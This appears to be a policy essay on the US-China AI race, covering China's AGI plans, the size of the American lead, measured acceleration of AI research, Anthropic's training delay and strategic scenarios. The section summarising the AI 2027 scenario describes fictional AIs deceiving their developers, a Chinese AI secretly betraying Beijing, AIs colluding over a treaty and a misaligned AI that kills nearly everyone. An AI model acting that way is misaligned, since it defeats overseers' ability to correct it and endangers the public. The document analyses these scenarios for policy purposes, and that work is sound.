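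The best case against this reading is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, written before the new plan appeared. It argues that Beijing doesn't see itself as choosing between AGI and adoption, because adoption brings in money and political support for frontier research, and that research gives China technology that foreigners can't withhold. Its main evidence is a series of official steps over eight years. The table lists these steps and adds the Five-Year Plan.

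| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Central government | Listed theory and mathematical models for general AI among its research aims |
| 2020 | Beijing city government, with national ministries | Backed a new institute for general AI |
| 2023 | Beijing city government | Promised computing power and data, and "new paths" to AGI |
| April 2025 | Shanghai city government | Set up a programme covering five branches of AGI |
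| August 2025 | Central government | Set goals to 2035 for AI throughout the economy |
| March 2026 | Central government | Promised to explore pathways towards AGI |

The 2017 plan, as the Jamestown Foundation quotes it, contains the same Chinese term for AGI as the 2026 wording, although Trivium China calls the latter the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The term was attached to mathematical theory in the earlier plan and now describes something China means to develop.

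The table shows steady interest but not a crash programme. Several of the Jamestown Foundation's examples are competitions and subsidies for companies that apply "general AI", a term that may mean little more than ordinary large models. The foundation also counts a 2018 speech by Xi as support for AGI, while acknowledging that he did not use the term.

Evidence from Chinese companies is stronger. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and AI-driven AI research more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), so its founder's ambitions are no longer purely private. But the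 Asia Society also found that Chinese developers generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

Chinese officials have also begun to talk about AI's dangers. In July, Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats as a hardening of tone. In November, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and it did not call for slowing down. Still, people who worry about an intelligence explosion usually already believe that one is possible.

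China's emphasis on adoption may partly reflect its shortage of chips and abundance of factories. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that these conditions lead Chinese scientists to expect AGI to grow out of robots learning from the physical world, while Americans, who have plenty of chips, expect a sudden explosion in software. If she is right, a better supply of chips could change China's aims, and its present policy is a poor guide to what it would do then.

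### Policies for a long competition

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for restraint in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. Restraint is a school of American foreign policy which holds that the United States is already very secure and should avoid most military commitments abroad. On this view, an AI gap between the United States and China matters only if it grows large enough to endanger American territory. They do not think China's pursuit of AI is an existential threat. They would still like the United States to lead, but they expect several centres of power.

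Their programme is mostly economic. The United States would invest in datacentres, energy and supply chains at home, regulate AI companies lightly, and form looser partnerships with countries that have the chips, minerals or money it needs. It would rely less on trade restrictions, partly because China can retaliate, as it controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium and processes 90 per cent of its rare earths. Drones and software might also allow a smaller army and a lower defence budget. The programme assumes that nuclear deterrence will continue to protect the country, which Bessent and Aschenbrenner doubt.

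Kapoor and colleagues focus on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they would not rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands or on aligning every model. They call resilience the most neglected defence. Edelman gives the example of cyber security, where AI could find flaws in the code of organisations that have never had a full-time security expert.

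Better defences are also their closest answer to misalignment, but only a partial one. Such defences would help a hospital survive an attack by criminals using AI, but they would help much less against a superintelligence that had escaped control.

Agreements with China would be narrow. Drexel suggests rules on autonomous weapons and AI-assisted editing of human genes, and thinks Washington would gain influence by writing them first. He also defends Atoms for Peace, which Dodge and Hochberg blame for spreading nuclear technology. He says it laid the foundation for the International Atomic Energy Agency and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors abroad. Edelman worries more about an incident, such as a downed aircraft, in which a system that uses some AI misfires and officials have little time to find out what happened. He wants the kind of difficult talks that American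 and Soviet officials held for decades. Such agreements would not require either side to count the other's chips, but they also would not stop a project to build superintelligence.

If there is no decisive race to win, the two countries would compete in the usual ways, by selling their AI abroad and using it at home. Arcesati cautions in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing is not guaranteed to do this well.

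### Fast progress and small chances

AI is advancing fastest in AI research and development, the work that matters most to an intelligence explosion. A Korean news report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026), describes a September paper by 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. At Anthropic, AI wrote less than 10 per cent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. The researchers warn of an intelligence explosion and think AI could carry out most complex AI research projects within two years. In June, Drexel had written that even many optimistic researchers were increasingly sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

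Kapoor and colleagues reply that the fast progress has come on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as code that must pass a test. They see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly, which is necessary because stronger models have since appeared.

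The adoption argument is about what happens after a model exists, so fast progress does not refute it. But AI is unusually easy to adopt in AI research, because the company that builds the model also uses it and needs no customer or regulator to agree. Slow adoption elsewhere might therefore do little to delay an intelligence explosion, even if turning the results into factories and weapons took years.

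Advocates of a race can also reply that even a small chance of permanent defeat may be enough to make a government hurry. Sheehan doubts that AI would bring a decisive advantage, but still thinks the two countries are in a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

The size of the danger from racing matters too. Let q be the amount by which racing lowers the chance of a ruinous defeat, L the loss from that defeat, and c the ordinary cost of racing. Let r be the amount by which racing raises the chance of a catastrophe such as a war or a loss of control, and D the damage that would do. Racing is worthwhile on average if

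q × L > c + r × D.

Suppose L and D are both 100 times c, and racing lowers the chance of defeat by five percentage points. Racing is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than four points. Nobody knows either figure that precisely, so a small chance of defeat is not enough by itself to decide whether to race. It is a better reason for measures that add little danger, such as protecting model weights and watching Chinese projects closely, than for a crash programme.

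China's current priorities offer only temporary reassurance. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was thankful in December 2025 that Beijing did not seem to believe strongly in AGI. But he warned, in a remark quoted by ChinaTalk, that the later a country comes to a technology, the higher the cost. If Chinese leaders changed their minds while still far behind in chips, they would have more reason to turn to theft or sabotage than if they had been racing all along.

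## How large the American lead is and what it can buy

American companies have a larger lead over Chinese companies in chips than in models. Their lead in models is a matter of months. The United States has added about seven times as much compute as China since 2022, and Nvidia alone is on course to produce about 25 times as much this year as Huawei.

### Months between models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average is slow to reflect recent change. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by only four months, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The gap is wider in cyber security,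 where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. Amodei (2026), who can also see Anthropic's unreleased models, wrote in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American companies were "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead".

Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure the gap. New models appear weeks or months apart and rarely have the same score, so researchers have to choose which ones to compare, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models scored 150 in January and 158 in July, and a Chinese model scored 154 in October. China is nine months behind if its model is compared with the January one, and three months behind if it is compared with the July one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 154 in April,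 which makes the gap six months. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines like this.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage of a test score instead, but their figures can't all belong to one series. The gap was 2.7 per cent in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, the state newspaper's report *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent and called that the lowest on record.

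Percentage gaps are also a poor measure of how long a model would take to catch up. If an American model answers 97 per cent of a test's questions correctly and a Chinese model answers 94 per cent, their scores differ by about 3 per cent, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes. Developers might need a month or a year to remove those mistakes. China can also be level or ahead in one skill and behind in others. In June, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a global ranking of how well models code with little human supervision.

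Nearly all these comparisons cover only released models. The analyst Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have stronger models in-house (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The lead between these internal models is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion, and no outsider has measured it. Anthropic says Chinese companies have also been moving towards keeping their best models private, so comparisons of public models may become less informative about both countries.

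### Why seven times the chips buys only seven months

Compute is the clearest American advantage, and it can also be measured in months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that world additions of AI compute double every nine months. If China's total doubled at the same rate, it would take a little over two years to reach the present American level. That is more than three times the average lead in models.

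The gap in chip production is larger still. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, cited by Anthropic, projects that Huawei's output will be only 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027, half this year's share. Nvidia also accounts for only part of American production. China has a larger share of installed compute than of production because it has bought, and sometimes smuggled, so many foreign chips. If that supply stopped, its share of the world's compute would gradually fall towards its share of production.

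A follower needs less compute than a leader because it can skip many of the leader's experiments once it learns which methods worked. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, while a Chinese company needs only enough chips in one place for a good training run.

Chips may matter more once AI systems do most of the research, because compute limits how many of those systems a company can run and how many experiments they can try. Anthropic therefore expects a compute advantage to produce better algorithms and then a lasting lead in models. That reasoning is sound as long as the better algorithms stay secret.

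Several kinds of leak reduce the American advantage, and each affects a different measure of it.

**Smuggling** adds to China's compute. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price in MIRI's draft agreement. Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia holds somewhat fewer. Newer chips cost less for the same processing power, so the number could be higher.

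**Distillation** narrows the gap between models without giving China any chips, but it works only on models that people outside the company can question.

Theft could remove the lead in a particular model overnight. In the AI Futures Project's forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, if American companies soon train an AI system as good as the best human AI researchers. With a seventh of America's compute, China could run only about a seventh as many copies of the stolen model if both countries devoted the same share of their chips to it. The recipe might be worth more than the weights in the long run because Chinese developers could improve on it.

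Open publication helps every developer who is behind. A published method lets them skip the experiments that led to it, and published weights let them skip the training as well. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An American lead of several months would therefore not prevent others from gaining such abilities for long.

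### Spending six months

Supporters of a wider lead want to use part of it for safety. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one, measured at the ordinary pace of progress, and stops improving its models for two months. In the first case below, the Chinese company keeps to the ordinary pace. In the second case, its AI systems increasingly speed up its research, to twice the ordinary pace in the first month, three times in the second and four times in the third.

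| Chinese company's pace | Progress during the pause | Gap at the end | Time needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 months' worth | 4 months' worth | 4 months |
| Accelerating | 5 months' worth | 1 month's worth | About a week |

The leader loses two calendar months by pausing in both cases. Acceleration shortens the initial lead, because the faster Chinese company would have reached the leader's starting point in two and a quarter months rather than six. A government that measured its lead at last year's pace could therefore plan a pause too long for its actual lead.

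If only the leader accelerates, the lead grows. Suppose the American company works at twice the ordinary pace for six months while the Chinese company keeps the ordinary pace. The American company would then be 12 months' worth of progress ahead, and a two-month pause would still leave it ten months ahead. So a planner would need to know whether Chinese research is also accelerating, but the best evidence so far comes from a single American company.

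### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published that evidence on 5 November. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

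Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

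Readers cannot fully check this conclusion and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). That reason is plausible, since publishing a list of what had worked would have reduced the lead.

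Public data supported the finding less clearly. On Epoch AI's index, the best models had improved at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, noted that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only after adding Anthropic's internal models, which METR could include and Epoch AI could not. Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after METR's report, scored above the earlier public trend, though a single model is limited evidence.

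Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. This surprised even people who expected an intelligence explosion. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. They now expect AI to match the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

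Nobody has published a comparable study of a Chinese company. Chip shortages should make it harder for Chinese developers to run large numbers of AI researchers, which would favour the leader. A stolen training recipe would help them make up some of the difference.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. He wanted companies to let in independent evaluators, democratic governments to help set the pace, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

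On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas 2026).

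Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It is between 12 and 23 per cent of his own estimate of the lead over China. But Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks the true postponement is slightly longer.

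The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its research. Its staff can keep looking for better algorithms with help from its existing models, and the chips reserved for pretraining can run other experiments. When the run begins in January, it can use any improvements found by then, so the model may be later than planned but also better.

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a much stronger model before using it for AI research. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Waiting slows the loop itself with each new model, so the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much the proposal would delay superintelligence.

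| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that matches the best AI researchers | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that matches the best AI researchers | About 2 months |
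| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

METR's finding in November surprised the model's makers, so the model cannot be trusted to estimate a delay to the day. Its comparison between measures is more reliable, because it depends on whether research continues and which AI systems do it. Lifland would prefer a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research, which would limit the research directly.

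The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security stops China from stealing the next model, the delay could preserve far more of the American lead than it uses up. Outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed inside the company. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

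The size of the lead would limit how long even a complete stop could last. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A lead of six to 12 months is too short for either, so the United States would have to lengthen its lead considerably or persuade China to slow down too.

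### Leverage or fear

Supporters of a wider lead expect it to help with that persuasion. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead through tighter chip controls and better security, to gain "more time and leverage". Lifland instead wants the United States to use its lead to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

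A country that is falling behind can keep racing, accept a deal, or try to sabotage the leader. A wider American lead makes racing less attractive to China, but it could push China toward either a deal or sabotage. Suppose that when the countries are level, Chinese leaders rate racing at 60 out of 100, a deal at 50 and sabotage at 30, so they race. If a wider lead reduces the value of racing to 20, they take the deal. But if it also makes them doubt that the United States would keep its promises, the value of a deal might fall to 25, and they would choose sabotage.

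On this reasoning, American leverage depends on both how far behind China is and how much it can trust the offer. IFP recommends that the two governments use their AI talks to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance, which could make a deal worth more to both. If the United States widened its lead but neglected this work, it might frighten Beijing without giving it an acceptable alternative.

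American leverage also depends on how large Chinese leaders believe the lead is. If they accept the figure in China Daily, they may see little reason to make concessions. The United States could show them its strongest internal models, but that might alarm them more than persuade them, and it would give away part of the lead.

Actual negotiations provide little evidence. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The gap was then close to its narrowest by the published percentages, so the two governments did not need a large American lead to begin cooperating. But a hotline doesn't reduce either country's capabilities, and China's willingness to have one is only weak evidence that it would accept limits on training.

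A better test would compare Beijing's responses to the same request as the gap changes. If the tighter chip rules of November widened the American lead and China then became more willing to discuss inspections, that would support the case for leverage. More theft, new limits on mineral exports or a crash programme to build AGI would support the case for fear. Either result would be hard to interpret, because China could be responding to trade or Taiwan instead. Records of Chinese leaders discussing the gap in private would be stronger evidence, but if American intelligence agencies have any, they have not published them.

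## What governments do in scenarios and exercises

Strategists have worked through what American and Chinese leaders might do if superintelligence were only months away. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues give their best guess at the future, drawing on about 25 exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In its Day After AGI exercises, RAND had participants act as a president's advisers and recorded what they recommended. Plan B, a short scenario within *AI 2040*, follows an American campaign to hold China back by force, which the AI Futures Project advises against.

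### Theft and contingency plans in *AI 2027*

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. To catch up, China's leader decides to gradually merge the country's AI research into one group led by DeepCent. The government also builds a closed zone for chips and researchers at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027, China's share of world compute has fallen to 10 per cent. DeepCent uses almost all of that compute, and more than half of it is in the zone.

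This concentration lets a country with few chips run one large project and guard it well, but it also gives an attacker a single target.

Chinese leaders meanwhile debate when to steal an American model. They expect OpenBrain to tighten its security after the first theft, so they may get only one attempt. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. The thieves use an insider's access to copy the weights from about 25 servers, taking 4 per cent of the file from each, in under two hours. The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do little damage, because 40 per cent of Chinese compute is already in the zone, which has no outside network connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

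Even with the stolen model, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August and working at half its pace, mainly because it has less compute. OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's compute, and all American companies together have 70 per cent.

By then AI systems dominate OpenBrain's research, and the White House draws up plans in case the American lead is threatened. One plan is to take datacentres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence within set limits. As a last resort, officials ask the Pentagon to plan kinetic strikes on Chinese datacentres. A much smaller group prepares for an AI system that escapes control, and arranges an emergency shutdown for datacentres. Diplomats consider what a treaty might look like, but officials prefer to widen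 the lead, and Chinese approaches lead to no agreement.

In October a whistleblower leaks a memo in which OpenBrain's safety researchers warn that its newest system, Agent-4, seems to be working against them. The evidence is circumstantial. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain, and the worried researchers ask the committee to stop the use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that slowing down would lose the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with kinetic strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The story then branches depending on how the committee votes.

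### Two votes and two endings

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Seizure of compute | Planned but never used | OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent |
| Who controls OpenBrain's chips | The company on paper, a misaligned AI in practice | A committee of executives and officials |
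| China's first request for a deal | Washington refuses | The two governments fail to agree |
| Later bargain | A treaty in 2029 that secretly serves both countries' AI systems | A treaty in 2028 in which China's AI betrays Beijing |
| Result | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | A world government under American control |

In the slowdown ending, outside experts question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and persuade OpenBrain to shut the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, writes out its reasoning in words that people can read, but it is much less capable. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so DeepCent has caught up by December.

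To protect the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Strategists use the term compute consolidation for a government moving chips owned by several companies to one project, by purchase, order or seizure. The sale raises OpenBrain's compute from twice DeepCent's to five times DeepCent's. The American share of the world's compute stays at 70 per cent because the chips only moved between American owners. The American compute outside OpenBrain, 20 per cent of the world's total, is in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

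The extra chips restore the lead slowly. In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold, so OpenBrain is only a third faster with five times the compute. Even so, in one month OpenBrain would make about four more years of ordinary progress than DeepCent, if neither ran into physical limits.

China asks for a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. Engineers have worked on ways to verify a deal, but neither government fully trusts them, and neither wants to be seen giving in. OpenBrain's AI later offers the president three broad options: do nothing, race for dominance or make a deal. The president chooses "We win, they lose".

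The two countries do reach a deal in July 2028, but their AI systems negotiate it. DeepCent's AI, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The American AI reports this to the White House, while the Chinese one tells Beijing only about a public treaty. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, built to enforce the bargain. Two years later, the two original AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup.

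The race ending includes almost the same exchange of chips, but neither country's AI is aligned, so the jointly designed successor serves neither country and eventually kills almost everyone. The treaty's technical measures work in both endings, and the outcome depends on whether Americans had aligned their own AI before it helped write the terms.

### What the endings depend on

If two committee members changed sides, the vote in one ending would become the vote in the other, but that does not mean a real pause would have an even chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They endorse the decision to slow down but not many of the choices that follow.

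The hopeful ending also depends on solving alignment quickly. OpenBrain has an aligned, transparent model by January 2028, three months after the vote. Kokotajlo has since scoffed at such a schedule. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he asked Luisa Rodriguez, "You think you can do all this in three months?" and said it would probably take more than a year. If the work had taken a year, OpenBrain would have fallen behind DeepCent while still using weaker models, and the seized chips might not have been enough to catch up.

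The vote is close because the committee believes that pausing alone would give China the lead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress largely depends on American progress and would slow too. That reasoning is weaker at the time of the vote, when DeepCent has lost its last spy inside OpenBrain and has AI systems doing its own research.

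In both endings, China is losing and therefore wants a deal, but Washington turns one down because it is ahead. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Supporters of a wider lead expect it to make China willing to negotiate, but the United States would still have to want an agreement at that point. The story cannot show that a real president would refuse, but it does suggest that the lead could affect American willingness as well as China's.

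### The story beside the events of 2026

Some of the story's background is close to the real 2026. China has a small share of AI compute, the two countries' best models are several months apart, and AI has begun to speed up AI research, as METR's study of Anthropic found. Kokotajlo and colleagues got their early figures largely by extending existing trends, so the resemblance is weak evidence about their political judgement.

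China has behaved differently from the story. Its new Five-Year Plan concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Although DeepSeek is partly state-owned, Chinese companies still compete with one another, and nobody has reported a single national project on the scale of DeepCent's. Anthropic says the real companies stay close to the frontier through talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, whereas China in the story does so by stealing a file.

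American behaviour only partly matches the scenario. The fictional OpenBrain's leaders will not slow down while DeepCent is two months behind. Anthropic, with Chinese rivals some months behind, chose to delay a training run, though it kept doing research. The fictional White House rejects Chinese approaches, whereas the real one has taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing. Stokes's recommendation to study military options came from a think tank, and the OECD's entry on his report recorded that no actual incident had occurred.

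None of these events tests the emergency decisions, which the story places in 2027 and 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues never expected the dates to be exact, and they warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research would be fully automated was the end of 2028, more than a year later than in the story.

### What RAND's players advised

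People with relevant experience make the choices in RAND's exercises. Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 two-hour sessions covering nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. The sessions took more than 1,400 hours of players' time in total, which implies an average of 13 or 14 people per session. The first published report covers six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots, which would be about 80 people at that average.

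A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The participants discuss what the crisis means for the United States, consider options their staffs present, and recommend one to the president. In the first round, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

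Players often wanted to help American companies move faster. They proposed public investment and looser energy rules, and identified ways to give companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how far to go, and RAND attributes much of the disagreement to players' existing beliefs about AGI.

The first such belief was that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Players who held it took more seriously the options that could speed up American development but might destabilise relations with China. They also favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean cutting short the government's usual procedures.

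The advice also depended on which dangers people worried about most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or accelerate America's, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. For example, an adviser who used the term for a system that could start an intelligence explosion next month would want a decision this week. Another, who used it for software that can do most office jobs, could recommend a commission of inquiry, and both might think they were discussing the same company's announcement.

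These patterns are plausible, but the exercise cannot show that the beliefs caused the advice. Players arrived with their own opinions, and someone who already favoured confronting China may have found a first-mover advantage easier to believe. RAND could test this by giving otherwise similar groups different intelligence briefings, one describing a lasting advantage and the other a brief one. Players also do not learn whether their recommendations would have calmed the crisis or made it worse, because the second round brings news from an American company rather than a Chinese reply to their first-round advice.

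China has no publicly known equivalent in 2026 to the scenario's crash programme. Beijing has promised only to explore pathways towards AGI. The American company's claim is easier to imagine. RAND's players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly what AGI would mean. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, about a fifth of the time in the scenario's 12-month Chinese plan.

### Plan B: holding China back by force

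Plan B starts from the same belief as Plan A, the joint slowdown that the AI Futures Project recommends. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes analysts who tell the American government that China will continue its research if the United States slows down alone. The president responds by negotiating in Plan A, whereas in Plan B, according to a summary by the company SmarterX, the president chooses to "fight China" with a US-led coalition.

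After China and Russia refuse to join, the president declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first. All American AI development moves into one organisation called the Project. The president controls it, and alignment researchers report to it. American cyberattacks shut down Chinese datacentres and damage chipmaking equipment. The United States then escalates to physical strikes.

It does not work for long enough. In 2031 analysts conclude that China will reach superintelligence by the end of the year. The president can either go to war or loosen the restraints on American AI and let superhuman systems take over. The scenario recommends rejecting both and looking for something better. It rates Plan B as worse than Plan A or Plan S, the complete shutdown, even when a government carries it out well. It also describes Plan B as easy to get wrong, in which case the world returns to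 an uncontrolled race with even less trust than before.

Whether Plan B can succeed depends largely on how long sabotage delays Chinese research. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow Chinese research by 25 per cent and later by 40 per cent. At those rates, a project that needed 12 more months would take 16 or 20. The extra four to eight months would help a government that had nearly solved alignment, but would do little for one that needed years.

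The author still chose the scenario's outcome, which is less developed than Plan A's. Discussing the scenario with readers of the AI Futures Project announcement, the author said that the shorter plans had less detail and deliberately ambiguous endings. A version in which sabotage delayed China by five years might have ended differently.

The reasons for ranking Plan B below a deal are clearer in an earlier guest post for the project by Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Marsh's Plan B had the United States build a lead of at least a year, sabotage projects that would not cooperate, and then spend the lead on alignment research done by AI. (In *AI 2040*, "burn the lead" has become the label for Plan C.) Marsh could see only four ways for such a race to end:

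- The United States builds AI that it can control, and uses it to impose its will on China and everyone else.
- It hands control to AI systems sooner, before anyone knows whether they are aligned.
- China sees one of these coming and escalates, perhaps to a world war.
- The two countries make a deal after all, when there are more chips to find and less trust between them.

A president who expects to need the fourth exit would do better to take it at the start. Marsh thinks the risk of a takeover, by AI or by a small group of people, is at most half as high under an early deal as under Plan B. Plan B would also concentrate power at home, because leaders could cite national security to keep the best models to themselves and avoid outside scrutiny.

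That comparison is between a deal both countries have already accepted and a race under way. Marsh thought the deal was the least likely of the plans, and ranked Plan B well above leaving the race to private companies. So a president whose offer Beijing had rejected could read the same argument as a reason to choose Plan B. Marsh would reply that the offer should stay open throughout.

### What taking the chips achieves

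Officials in *AI 2027* first make plans to seize compute if the American lead comes under threat. When the president does seize it, the immediate benefit is safety. OpenBrain has already given up its lead to replace a dangerous system, and the extra chips let it continue with models that people can understand. Closing the other American projects also removes five competitors that could have pressured OpenBrain to hurry.

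Three months later, the United States is using the seized chips to pursue dominance. Nobody in the story has reserved them for alignment research, and the growing American advantage lets the president reject a deal with a rival that badly wants one. Consolidating compute can therefore serve either safety or dominance, depending on what the people who then control the chips decide to do with them.

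In the slowdown ending, those people are a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world. Their main protection against one another is that each member can read the others' conversations with the AI. This makes it hard for one member to plot against the rest, but it would not stop the whole committee from acting together against the public.

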